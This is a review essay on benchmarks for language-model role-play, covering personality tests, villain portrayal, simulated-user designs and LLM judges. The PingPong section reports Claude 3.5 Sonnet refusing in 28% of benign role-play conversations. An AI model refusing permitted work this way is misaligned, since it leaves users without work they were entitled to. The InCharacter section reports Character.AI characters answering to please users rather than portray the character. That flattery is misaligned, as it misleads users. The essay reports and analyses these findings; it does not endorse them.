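A single reply is too little to establish a whole personality, so *InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 psychological scales to test the personalities of models playing 32 well-known characters, from series such as *Harry Potter* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Fans had already provided answers for the characters on two of the scales: the Big Five, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and 16Personalities, which sorts people into four-letter types.

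Previous studies had models fill in the questionnaires as the character. This conflicts with the role, since a wizard in the middle of an adventure doesn't normally rate statements from 1 to 5, and the chosen numbers may not match how the model plays him. *InCharacter* uses an interview instead:

1. A language model turns each statement into an open question. "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences", for instance, becomes a question about whether the character values them. The character answers each question in a fresh conversation.
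2. A second model, the interviewer, reads the answers about one trait and gives a score. The character's name is hidden from it, so that it can't simply recall the character's type.
3. The researchers check whether the score falls on the same side of the midpoint as the fans' verdict, taken from votes on a website called the Personality Database. They ignore any trait on which the vote was between 40% and 60%.

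For the other 12 scales, people who knew the characters supplied the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct results when GPT-3.5 played the characters and GPT-4 interviewed them.

| Method | Big Five, single traits | Big Five, all traits | 16Personalities, single traits | 16Personalities, all traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 63.3 | 7.3 | 65.6 | 21.9 |
| Interview | 76.6 | 31.2 | 80.7 | 44.8 |

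Wang and colleagues' main result is the 80.7% score, but random guessing would score 50%. The model matched the fans on every trait for fewer than half of the characters. Characters on Character.AI scored only 52.2% and 52.9% on single traits. According to Wang and colleagues, these characters' answers tended to please the user instead of portraying the character.

The study uses agreement with fans as evidence both that interviews work better than questionnaires and that the models play the characters faithfully. Better interviewing and better role-play would each raise agreement, so the score alone can't separate them. The strongest independent evidence for the method is a check on 100 cases, in which GPT-4's trait scores correlated at 0.925 with human ratings of the same answers. This supports GPT-4's scoring of the answers, but the answers only show how a character describes itself, and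 a model can have Harry call himself brave and then play him as a coward.

Human personality scales may not be valid for models at all. Psychologists trust these scales because people's answers to related questions tend to go together and to predict their behaviour. A model playing a role may not have such a stable pattern. The table shows that the same model, in the same role, appears to have a different personality when the format changes. *Can LLM “Self-report”?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such questionnaires are valid for chatbots. Zhou and colleagues left personality tests out of CharacterBench because the tests need a very detailed character profile and standardized conditions.

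In CharacterEval's personality test of 54 characters, GPT-3.5 scored 65.3%, the fourth-best result of 14 models. But it had the worst ratings for character consistency, so it could apparently identify a character's personality type without being able to play the character.

Fan labels have their own problems. They are fixed, though characters change, and Wang and colleagues give James Bond as an example. They are also public, so the model playing a character can still draw on what fans say about him online, even when his name is hidden from the interviewer.

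### How much of a score is recall?

When Peng and Chen hid the characters' names, GPT-4o's character consistency score on CharacterEval fell by about 3%, and the other two models' scores barely fell. About half of GPT-4o's loss came from the behaviour metric, which dropped from 2.839 to 2.607. Its knowledge accuracy hardly changed, from 3.029 to 2.986.

When Peng and Chen gave GPT-4o the character's personality type, its behaviour score rose from 2.541 to 3.337. That rise accounts for about nine-tenths of the gain in character consistency, while accuracy of knowledge fell slightly. In one of their examples, Draco Malfoy's reply has no bracketed action when the model isn't given his name, opens with "(Scoffs)" when it is, and has him scoff and cross his arms when the personality type is added. CharacterRM may be rewarding stage directions as much as fidelity to the character.

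Peng and Chen, who presented the work at the dialogue conference SIGDIAL in 2026, conclude that hiding characters' names makes evaluation more rigorous. It probably does, but a model can still guess that the unnamed character is Malfoy, because the question to him mentions Potter and Gryffindor. The two human judges assessed only the effect of adding a personality type, so their evaluation doesn't show whether hiding names helps.

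Newly invented characters make a cleaner test because no model can have read about them. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, compared 109 characters from films, dramas and animations with 102 new ones. All had profiles of similar length and detail, averaging about 550 to 620 words. Five open-weight models played the characters in an interview test scored from 1 to 5 and in longer scenes scored out of 100.

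In the interviews, scores for famous and invented characters never differed by more than 0.07 points. In the scenes, the invented characters scored slightly higher, by 1.7 to 4.5 points, but the difference was significant for only one model. When Jun and colleagues swapped names and other personal details between famous and invented characters, scores changed by at most about 0.2 points in the interviews and 1 point in the scenes.

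Recall therefore adds very little when the profile is good. Jun and colleagues warn that this may not hold for thin profiles. A prompt that only tells the model to be Hermione depends entirely on recall. Detailed plot questions do too, because a 600-word profile cannot cover the plots of seven novels.

### Villains

The characters' morals made a much larger difference than their fame. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. The model receives a profile and a scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A judge model then lists every lapse from the character and rates its severity from 1 to 5. The score is

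S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D<sub>m</sub> + 0.15T,

where D is the total severity, D<sub>m</sub> the worst single lapse and T the number of turns the character speaks. Suppose a model gives the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon ten turns, with one lapse of severity 3 and one of severity 4. Its score is 5 − 3.5 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.6.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
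| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The models' performance drops most between good people with flaws and egoists, so their difficulty starts with selfishness rather than evil. They also tended to replace scheming with open aggression. In a scene where a manipulative queen tries to charm her way into a rival's tower, GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 had the two insult and shove each other.

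Yi and colleagues attribute the poor villain portrayals to safety training, because it teaches models to be honest and helpful and the worst-played traits included deceit and selfishness. They add that Claude models, known for strict safety training, rank high on Arena, a general chatbot leaderboard, but low for villains. This evidence is only suggestive, since Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 took the bottom two places for villains. The penalties for individual traits don't fully fit the explanation either, as cruel villains had a lower average penalty (3.33) than loyal moral paragons (3.43). Manipulators may simply be harder to write because they say one thing while wanting another.

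Jun and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They confirmed that all five of their models played immoral characters worse, by 5.9 to 9.2 points in the longer scenes. They then compared OLMo-3.1-32B before and after preference training, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer.

| Character fidelity | Moral characters | Immoral characters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
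| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |

The first gap was not statistically significant, but the second was. Preference training made the model slightly more faithful to good characters and roughly halved its fidelity to bad ones. The model had played the bad characters better before this training, so it must already have had some of the skill. In another experiment, Jun and colleagues raised two models' fidelity scores for immoral characters without retraining them, by favouring words that the immoral parts of the profile made more likely. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 6.39 to 14.38 and Mistral-Small's from 15.78 to 24.38. This also makes it unlikely that the judge was just giving nasty replies low scores.

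A low villain score therefore seems to reflect training at least as much as lack of skill, though the before-and-after comparison covers only one model family. Preference training is also broader than safety training, so the cause could be a general tendency to give agreeable answers. When the average includes story quality and how human the characters seem, good characters were already 4.5 points ahead before preference training. Jun and colleagues accept that conflict and manipulation may be harder to portray anyway.

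Some benchmarks reward behaviour that Yi and colleagues count as failure in *Too Good to be Bad*. One of CharacterBench's moral dimensions adds immoral traits to a character's profile and gives higher scores to models that stay moral anyway. Nearly all the models tested scored above 4.5 out of 5. A model that played Joffrey as a kind and thoughtful king would score well on that dimension but badly in *Too Good to be Bad*.

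## Judging simulated conversations: RPBench-Auto, PingPong and their successors

In a simulated conversation, the language model under test plays the character, a second model plays the user and a third judges the result. The tested model writes all the character's lines, whereas in a fixed dialogue it continues from lines it didn't write. To test the effect of those earlier lines, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, took five real conversations, rewrote the character's earlier lines in better or worse prose without changing the events, and had four models continue them. On a five-point scale, the continuations averaged 4.64 after the better lines and 4.30 after the worse ones. The difference was 0.57 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.10 for GPT-5.1.

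The company Boson AI released RPBench-Auto in August 2024, and the independent researcher Ilya Gusev published *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) the same year. The two benchmarks use simulated conversations in similar ways and differ mainly in scoring. *PingPong* has judges rate each reply on its own, while RPBench-Auto has a judge compare the model's replies with those of a fixed baseline model.

### From the prompt to the leaderboard

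In *PingPong*, the model under test receives a character card. One card describes Makise Kurisu, an 18-year-old neuroscientist who is logical, sarcastic and easily irritated. She posts on an internet forum under a silly name but would never admit it. The prompt also includes sample dialogue and instructions to keep answers fairly short and never refuse.

GPT-4o Mini plays the user. It gets a short summary of the character and a situation to act out, here to convince Kurisu that she is a bot. It doesn't see the full card, because real users seldom know everything about a character. It begins by telling her she seems oddly robotic. Llama 3.1 405B, playing Kurisu, narrows her eyes, calls logic a strength in a scientist and asks what is wrong with being "programmed" to be brilliant. When the user suggests that she is part of a larger story, she scoffs that this sounds like a bad sci-fi novel.

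Two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, then read the whole conversation along with the card. They score each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fits the character, how entertaining it is and how fluent its language is. Before scoring a reply, they must quote it and explain its problems. They also note whether the model refused to continue.

Each model has 64 of these conversations, one for each combination of eight characters and eight situations, and they average 4.5 replies each. Some situations imitate common user behaviour, and others are designed to make the model break character. The leaderboard shows the average of the three scores, with a penalty for models that write unusually long replies, because judges tend to favour length. In English, Llama 3.1 405B's final score was 4.63, just behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.65. Testing a model cost less than $3, which made it practical to test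 more than 40 models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first even though it refused at some point in 28% of its English conversations. Gusev had chosen characters and situations suitable for a general audience, so there was no good reason to refuse. The leaderboard lists refusals in a separate column and doesn't deduct points for them, so someone choosing a model for a chat service would have to read that column too.

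### How closely the judges agree with people

Five native Russian speakers who also knew English rated 250 English and 265 Russian samples on the same three criteria. The table shows how their average ratings correlate with the judges' ratings.

| Judge and language | Character | Entertainment | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, English | 0.448 | 0.616 | 0.115 | 0.554 |
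| GPT-4o, English | 0.396 | 0.541 | 0.283 | 0.517 |
| Average of both, English | 0.460 | 0.646 | 0.250 | 0.604 |
| Average of both, Russian | 0.435 | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.612 |

Averaging the two judges' scores gave better overall agreement than either judge alone. But in both languages the judges predicted what people found entertaining much better than what people found true to the character. The low figure for English fluency matters less, since most models made hardly any mistakes and the annotators were not native speakers.

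An overall correlation of about 0.6 looks modest, but the human annotators didn't agree with each other very well either. For the English samples, correlations between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.22 to 0.55. The annotator who agreed least with the group's average correlated with it at 0.61, about the same as the two judges, though that average included the annotator's own ratings. In Russian, all five annotators correlated with the average at 0.70 or more, clearly better than the judges.

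These figures are for individual samples, but the leaderboard ranks models by their average scores over 64 conversations. Averaging removes much of the random error in a judge's scores but not a consistent preference for one model's style, so people might still rank the models differently.

### RPBench-Auto and the fixed opponent

RPBench-Auto has a character-based part and a scene-based part. According to Gusev, it is based on the same assumptions as *PingPong*, and its scenes are the closest equivalent to *PingPong*'s situations. Because its judge compares two sets of replies, the natural score is a win rate against the baseline.

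Gusev compared *PingPong*'s model rankings with those from the scene-based part of RPBench-Auto and found a Spearman correlation of 0.84. The reported p-value of 0.001 suggests that the comparison covered only about 11 models. *PingPong*'s correlation with a creative writing benchmark was lower, at 0.53 over 21 models. One would expect this pattern if the two role-play benchmarks measure the same quality and creative writing is a related but different one. However, both role-play benchmarks use language models as users and as judges, so they may also share biases.

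Claude 3 Opus was one of the main exceptions. Gusev attributes its different rank to RPBench-Auto's lack of a length penalty. Opus had the highest average in *PingPong*'s English table before the penalty, 4.71. Its replies were about two and a half times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and the penalty reduced its score to 4.56.

The 0.84 correlation is between two automatic rankings, so it can't show whether people would agree with RPBench-Auto. Boson AI's later benchmark, *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), includes a comparison with human ratings, but it tests a different task, in which a model invents and runs a text-based game.

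Comparing each model with a fixed opponent makes the judge's task easier, since the judge only has to pick the better reply, not assign a score. The comparison can also separate good models that would get nearly the same rating. *PingPong*'s ten best English models all scored between 4.50 and 4.65 on a five-point scale, which leaves little room for better models to score higher.

The trouble is that an opponent gets old. Suppose one model beats the baseline in 95% of comparisons and a newer one does so in 97.5%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse contests, each player has a strength *s*, and

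P(A beats B) = s<sub>A</sub> / (s<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>B</sub>).

If the baseline's strength is 1, these two models have strengths of 19 and 39, so the newer one should beat the older one in 39/58, or 67%, of direct comparisons. If their win rates against the baseline had been 50% and 52.5%, the same gap of 2.5 points would have meant winning only 52.5%. Near the top, a big difference in quality produces only a small difference in win rate, which also depends on a handful of losses, some of which may be the judge's mistakes.

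A benchmark's maintainers can fix this by choosing a stronger baseline, but then they must retest the old models or give up comparing them with the new ones. This upkeep takes money and attention, and Gusev notes that most role-play benchmarks lack long-term support, possibly because of the cost.

A win rate also doesn't show why a model wins. One model may beat the baseline by being funnier and another by being more faithful, and both could score 60%. *PingPong*'s separate marks would distinguish them, to the extent that its judges can.

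Comparing two models in a live conversation is also difficult because, after the first reply, the user has different things to respond to. The benchmark can let the conversations diverge, in which case the judge has to compare replies to different messages. Or it can make both models continue the same history, but then at least one of them is continuing lines it didn't write.

CharacterArena, which Ye and colleagues built, compares models directly with each other instead of with a fixed baseline. Each pair of models takes part in 50 simulations of 15 turns each, and DeepSeek-R1 judges which dialogue is better. This avoids the problem of a weak baseline, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added. Ten models form 45 pairs and need 2,250 comparisons, while comparing each model with one outside baseline would take 500.

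### Putting characters into scenes

CoSER, a benchmark from 2025, uses scenes from well-known novels instead of chats between a user and a character. According to Jun and colleagues, one "actor" model plays all the characters in turn and tries to recreate the scene. As in Yi and colleagues' test of villains, the judge counts flaws, weights them by severity and corrects for length, since a longer scene gives the model more chances to make mistakes. A list of flaws is more useful to a developer than a rating alone because it shows what to fix.

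When one model plays every role, no outside partner can make the conversation easier or harder. But writing one character badly can make the others worse. If the model writes a dull Karenin, its Anna has less to react to. It could also avoid a difficult moment by never having the other characters provoke one.

The scene description also matters. Jun and colleagues used CoSER's method to compare famous characters with invented ones. Their data had no scene descriptions, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them. Their finding that fame made little difference therefore applies to scenes that Gemini made up, which had no original for the role-playing model to draw on.

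*FURINA* (2025) builds custom role-play benchmarks from 6,556 scene fragments taken from 80 Chinese and 100 English books. Each fragment includes the setting, the characters' motives and the original dialogue, and a character's profile can change over the course of the story. The system places a user's chosen character in a suitable number of these scenes, where it talks to the existing characters.

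A game studio could use this to test a newly invented pirate captain without writing a benchmark from scratch, and could add its own scenes. *FURINA* also includes a ready-made benchmark of established and invented characters, on which o3 did best in English and DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese. If two studios build their own benchmarks, their scores are not comparable, because each has tested different characters in different scenes. The original dialogue is also less useful as a reference once a new character has joined the conversation.

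### Starting from the user

*RMTBench* has 80 characters, some with detailed backgrounds and others with only a few traits, and more than 8,000 rounds of dialogue built around explicit user motives. For example, a user who has failed an exam might want comfort from a stern headmaster or a kind friend. A good reply has to satisfy the user while staying true to the character, and a test based only on the character's biography would not check whether it satisfies the user.

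As Zhu and colleagues point out, the user's messages in *RMTBench* are fixed in advance. Every model therefore gets the same questions, which makes comparison fairer. But if the model's character asks the user a question, the user's next message may not answer it.

Zhu and colleagues built their own benchmark, PALATE, around the idea that people want different things. Five volunteers chatted with characters and rated every reply they received, which produced about 1,000 rated turns per person. The team then made two things for each volunteer:

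1. A simulated user, which is a copy of Qwen3.5-35B fine-tuned on that person's messages. It can also end the conversation, as the real person would.
2. A personal rubric, which a model wrote after seeing what the person had rated high and low. One volunteer's rubric rewards playful repartee and bounded tension, while another's rewards awkward restraint and slow warmth.

Each simulated user talked to 16 models playing the same ten characters, twice per character. GPT-5.5 scored the conversations with the personal rubric and two general rubrics, one for single replies and one for the whole conversation. All scores below are out of 5.

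| Model | Single replies | Whole conversation | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.73 | 4.18 | 4.18 | 3.69 | 4.13 | 3.43 | 3.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.57 | 4.32 | 4.04 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 3.53 | 3.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.50 | 4.02 | 4.35 | 3.72 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.53 | 3.85 | 4.23 | 3.64 | 4.21 | 3.28 | 3.89 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.28 | 3.42 | 4.37 | 3.61 | 4.07 | 2.83 | 3.88 |
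| MiniMax M2-her | 3.30 | 2.80 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.60 | 2.75 | 3.26 |
| CoSER-Llama-3.1-70B | 2.86 | 2.23 | 3.30 | 3.05 | 3.43 | 2.46 | 3.32 |

No model was best for every user. Qwen3-Max, for example, came first for User 1 and thirteenth for User 4. GPT-5.4 wrote the best single replies, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best whole conversations, with higher marks for developing relationships and recovering from misunderstandings.

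Many of the differences at the top are tiny, though, and the same three models came last for all five users: MiniMax M2-her, CoSER-Llama and Grok 4.3. The first two are specialized role-play models, so special training did not guarantee success with these users.

The personal rubrics are also less reliable than the table suggests. Zhu and colleagues took pairs of replies from the same conversation that the real volunteer had rated differently, and checked whether the automatic score put them in the right order. When the judge could also see the volunteer's next message, the personal rubrics were right 61.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of that improvement came from Users 3 and 4, at 71% and 74%, while the other three were at 53% or 54%. Qwen3-Max's first place with User 1 therefore rests on a rubric that predicts User 1's preferences only slightly better than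 guessing.

The general rubric did even worse. It was right 48.0% of the time, or 50.7% with the next message, which is no better than chance. This casts doubt on using a general quality score to measure what users enjoy. However, the test was hard because all the volunteers' conversations were with one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and replies from one model in one conversation tend to be similar in quality. The general rubric may do better at telling a good model from a bad one.

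PALATE's rankings barely changed between the two repetitions, with correlations of at least 0.959. They changed more with a different judge. On a subset of the data, GPT-5.5's ranking for whole conversations correlated at 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.8's and 0.53 with DeepSeek V4 Pro's. For the personal scores, both correlations were above 0.9.

### A judge that asks its own questions

An ordinary simulated user can fail to test part of a character. Kurisu, for example, has a secret forum account, but the simulated user has no information about it, so the subject may never come up. The judge can still give the conversation full marks for character without any evidence of how the model would protect her secret.

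*TRACE BENCH* deals with this by using one model, Qwen3.6-27B, as both user and judge. Its 200 checklists, each made from a character's profile, have 5,498 items in all. During the conversation, the user model sees the whole profile and the checklist. It can't mention them or ask the character to recite facts, so it has to bring up each point naturally, for example by misunderstanding something or pressing for an answer the character should refuse to give.

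After each reply, the user model updates the checklist and records the evidence. A pass can later become a failure, but a failure is permanent, so a tested model that keeps a secret nine times and reveals it the tenth still fails that item. The user model can also abandon an item that would make no sense in the scene. The conversation ends only when every item has a verdict, so its length varies, and the tested model has more chances to fail if the user model needs more turns to finish the checklist.

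To see what free conversation misses, the team made checklists for 95 conversations that the company MiniMax had published, in which its M2 model played characters and no checklist guided the user. M2 then played the same characters with the *TRACE BENCH* user. The table gives the share of the 1,112 checklist items that the conversations had tested after a given number of messages, and how many of those items M2 had failed.

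| Messages | Free conversation: tested | Free conversation: failed | With checklist: tested | With checklist: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 51.7% | 2 | 56.0% | 40 |
| 25 | 58.0% | 8 | 84.4% | 106 |
| 47 | 65.3% | 14 | 99.1% | 184 |
| 65 | 69.1% | 18 | 99.9% | 185 |
| 102 | 73.7% | 24 | – | – |

The 99.9% is not surprising, because the user model knows the checklist and is supposed to continue until it has covered every item. M2's pass rates are more informative. It passed 97% of the items that came up in the full free conversations, but 83% when the user model deliberately tested it. Free conversations seem to leave out many of the difficult moments, so a model can look more faithful than it is.

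MiniMax's own judge gave one of the free conversations an average score of 99.5, although it covered only five of the nine items on the checklist. The conversation was about an old photograph and never touched on the character's mafia secrets. *TRACE BENCH* describes it as one of five representative examples, but together the five covered an unusually low 40% of their items, compared with 74% for all 95 conversations.

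If a profile item doesn't come up in 102 messages of ordinary chat, many users may never notice whether the model gets it right. *TRACE BENCH*, which aims to cover the whole profile, is therefore better suited to finding faults before release than to estimating how often users will encounter them.

### The habits of simulated users

All these designs except CoSER's need someone to talk to the character, and a language model doesn't talk like most people. Zhu and colleagues tested this by showing a judge model a real conversation with two candidates for the user's next message, one written by the volunteer and one by a simulator, and asking it to pick the human's. The judge would pick a perfect simulator's message half the time.

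DeepSeek V4 Flash, prompted to play the user, fooled the judge in 18% of cases, or 24% when the prompt included a description of the volunteer. The simulators trained on the volunteers' own messages fooled it in 56% of cases. They were based on a different model, but that model almost never fooled the judge without training. For User 2 the figure was 68%, higher than a perfect imitation would score, because the judge usually found the simulator more human than the person.

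Zhu and colleagues also cite other researchers' findings that prompted user simulators are wordy, sound like assistants and are unrealistically patient. Each of these habits could change a role-play score. A wordy user gives the character more material. A patient one keeps talking to a boring character, so the benchmark records a long, coherent conversation that a real person would have abandoned.

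Gusev sorted real conversations from the chatbot app Chai into topics. *PingPong*'s situations cover five of the twelve topics listed, which account for 30% of the data. They leave out the two most common, friendly interactions and casual greetings. These may be harder for a model than they sound, because when a user types only "hey", the model has to come up with something to talk about.

To find out how much the simulated user affects the ranking, Gusev had six models play the user with eight models under test, while the judge stayed the same. On average, changing the user reversed the order of about six of the 28 pairs of tested models, and changing the judge instead reversed about seven. Gusev concludes that the judge matters more, but the difference is small. With GPT-4o Mini as the user, Gemini 1.5 Pro came third and Qwen 2.5 72B sixth, and with GPT-4o they traded places. Some of this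 reordering is probably chance, since nearly tied models can change order in any new set of conversations.

*TRACE BENCH* reports that its ranking stayed stable when the team replaced the model that played the user. However, better tactics for provoking failures changed both the scores and the order of the models, so the results depend heavily on what the user asks about. The ranking may have stayed stable under different user models only because those models all follow the same instructions.

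*RPGBENCH* avoids a simulated user's habits by picking the player's action at random from three that the model running the game offers each round. Yu and colleagues also check the game's rules with a program, so part of the score doesn't need a judge. But real players don't choose at random, and the model under test writes the options, so it can steer the game towards what it does well.

Another approach is to test the simulated user before relying on it. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives a model a persona and has it fill in surveys, chat, browse websites and use desktop software. A program then checks whether traits that the task doesn't mention affect what the model does. This is a stricter test than asking whether its messages sound human, since a simulated user can copy an impatient person's spelling but continue a long, dull conversation that such a person would leave.

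Even PALATE's trained simulators learned only from five volunteers' conversations with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they rated 4.2 out of 5 on average. Nobody has checked how those volunteers would react to the other 15 models, and someone who was patient with a fairly good character might leave a bad one after two replies.

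## Studies that test the LLM judges

In *PingPong*, changing the judge moved slightly more models in the ranking than changing the simulated user did. Most benchmark makers check their judge against a small set of human ratings, but two projects from 2025 focus mainly on judges. One tests whether a judge can recognize who is speaking, and the other tests whether a judge prefers the same replies that people do.

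### Who is speaking?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that a judge can't assess how well a model plays a character unless it can work out who is speaking. For each item, the judge sees two lines of dialogue, is told who spoke the first, and has to identify who spoke the second from several candidates with profiles. It gives each candidate a probability, and its answer counts as correct if the real speaker gets the highest.

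In one item, Harry Potter wants to know what Malfoy is up to, and someone tells him he is getting obsessed. The possible speakers are Ron, Hermione, Ginny and Harry himself. A human reader can easily see that the answer is Ron, because the item includes Harry's private thought, "Why doesn't Ron understand how important this is?" Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75% and Ron 10%, on the grounds that the reply was too measured for Ron.

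The benchmark has three tracks.

| Track | Items | Source | What the judge identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary | 26,208 | 771 English novels | The character |
| Drama | 1,658 | Chinese scripts from CharacterEval's data | The character |
| Expertise | 699 | Videos in which an expert explains a subject at five levels | The level, from child to expert |

For the novels and scripts, the three wrong answers are the profiles closest to the real speaker's according to three different text-similarity programs, one from each. The expertise track uses the other four levels as wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues then removed very short lines and every item for which the model Qwen-max gave the real speaker a probability above 50%, leaving 28,565 of more than 110,000 items.

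| Judge | Real speaker ranked first | Real speaker in top two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 91.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Qwen-max | 36.1% | 77.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.4% | 71.6% |

Guessing among four candidates would score 25% and 50%. Twenty volunteers, half undergraduates and half PhD students, averaged 90.8% on 50 items. Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet "human enough" to judge role-play.

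The 22-point gap between Gemini and the volunteers is hard to interpret because they answered different questions. The volunteers saw only items that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently gotten wrong, so DeepSeek-R1 would score zero on them. Zhou and colleagues call the comparison conservative because these items are difficult. But an item that DeepSeek-R1 gets wrong can be easy for a person, as the one about Ron shows. Testing Gemini and the volunteers on the same random sample would give a fair comparison.

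The human study shows that many of the models' errors are real errors. People agreed with the answer key about nine times in ten, so the key must be mostly right for the study's 50 items. The result mainly applies to novels, which supplied 45 of the items. People got 93% of those right but only 60% of the three drama items, which are too few to support any conclusion about scripts.

The filter also makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary dialogue. Qwen-max must have ranked the real speaker first on every item that the 50% rule removed. If that rule accounts for nearly all the discarded items, Qwen-max was correct on about 83% of items before filtering and 36% afterwards. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the surviving items are best seen as hard cases for Qwen models and others of similar ability.

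Some of the candidate lists are also faulty. In one example, "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" are separate options. In another, from *A Storm of Swords*, the answer key names Tywin Lannister as the speaker, but the paper's analysis names Tyrion. The same item also lists "Lord Tywin Lannister" as a separate option. The method of choosing wrong answers makes such duplicates more likely, because the profile most similar to a character's may be that same character's under another name. The paper doesn't report how common these faults are.

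### What helps, and whether judges need this skill

Role-play training made models worse at recognizing characters. ByteDance sells role-play versions of two of its Doubao models, and both did worse than the originals on all three tracks. Doubao 1.5 Pro fell from 44.9% to 38.7% on the literary track and from 47.6% to 34.1% on the drama track. Zhou and colleagues suggest that memorizing role-play patterns interferes with reasoning. The training may simply have made the models less likely to follow unusual instructions. A small Llama model trained on CoSER's novels couldn't produce usable answers.

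Reasoning helped more, but it didn't guarantee a good score. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for the similar Qwen2.5-32B. A Qwen model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached only 41.4%, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 41.7%, about the same as GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both beat QwQ-32B. Five worked examples raised DeepSeek-V3's score on the literary track from 43.3% to 54.1%, while taking a majority vote over several attempts made little difference.

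These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current judges. The claim that judges need to be able to identify who is speaking is also doubtful, because a working judge normally knows this already. *PingPong*'s judges read the character card, and *TimeChara*'s also read a label stating what the character may know. A judge might be unable to identify the speaker of an isolated line and still be able to tell a good portrayal of a named character from a bad one.

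The high top-two scores support the same conclusion, because the best models nearly always narrowed the choice to two similar characters. A judge usually has to decide only whether a reply suits a character such as Ron, and rarely whether it suits him better than it suits his sister.

*PersonaEval* can reveal when a judge has reduced a character to a stereotype, which makes it useful even though judges don't have to guess the speaker in practice. Gemini ruled out Ron as the speaker of one remark because it seemed too careful for him, although he makes that remark in the book. If a model playing Ron wrote the same line, a judge with the same stereotype might mark it down as out of character.

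### Which reply do people prefer?

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on a task closer to their actual use. The judge is given a character's profile and a conversation with two possible last replies, and has to pick the reply that people preferred. Many of the tested judges are reward models, which give each reply a number instead of writing a verdict.

The material comes from four existing role-play datasets, including CharacterEval and CharacterBench. Where a dataset had no pairs of replies, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote an alternative to the original reply. It also lightly reworded the original so that a judge couldn't identify the better reply just by telling human prose from a model's. Three annotators then kept a pair only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in the others. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, 713 passed an automatic filter, and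 the annotators kept 172.

Rewording the originals cut the annotators' rate of disagreement from 14.2% to 2.8%, so ambiguous questions can seldom explain a judge's errors. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of five judges got right. InternLM2-20B was the best of the general reward models, and CharacterRM is CharacterEval's trained judge.

| Sub-task | InternLM2-20B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | CharacterRM | RoleRM |
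|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative (starting and advancing a story) | 70.4 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 59.3 | 90.7 |
| Changes of scene | 72.7 | 68.2 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 90.9 |
| Role consistency | 67.6 | 66.9 | 66.2 | 56.3 | 80.3 |
| Following instructions | 76.0 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| Safety | 66.1 | 78.8 | 60.2 | 52.5 | 91.5 |
| Coherence over several turns | 68.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 82.5 |
| Attractiveness | 75.0 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 55.9 | 88.2 |
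| Average | 70.6 | 69.1 | 67.6 | 61.1 | 88.3 |

Four general reward models averaged between 47% and 54%, which is no better than guessing. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 430 pairs, on which a model that guessed would usually average between 45% and 55%. Each sub-task would have only 50 to 71 pairs, so differences of a few points within a sub-task mean very little.

Newer and larger models had no clear advantage. GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 69.3% on the *RoleRMBench Leaderboard*. Ding and colleagues tried two ways of prompting these models, direct comparison and separate ratings, and reported whichever did better.

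Both benchmarks tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which allows a rough check of *PersonaEval*'s claim that judges need to be able to recognize speakers. Claude was 21 points better at recognizing speakers, but this brought no visible benefit in predicting people's preferences, where it scored 65.2% against GPT-4o's 69.1%. The difference in preference scores could be chance, and two models can't establish a pattern.

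### Training a better judge

RoleRM is a model with 8 billion parameters that Ding and colleagues trained to judge role-play. In about 35,000 conversations, annotators ranked five replies to the same message from best to worst, so they didn't have to decide what a score of 3 or 4 means. The team split the rankings into pairs and trained the model to give the preferred reply in each pair a higher score. They used the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply. A difference of 2 points gives a probability of 88%.

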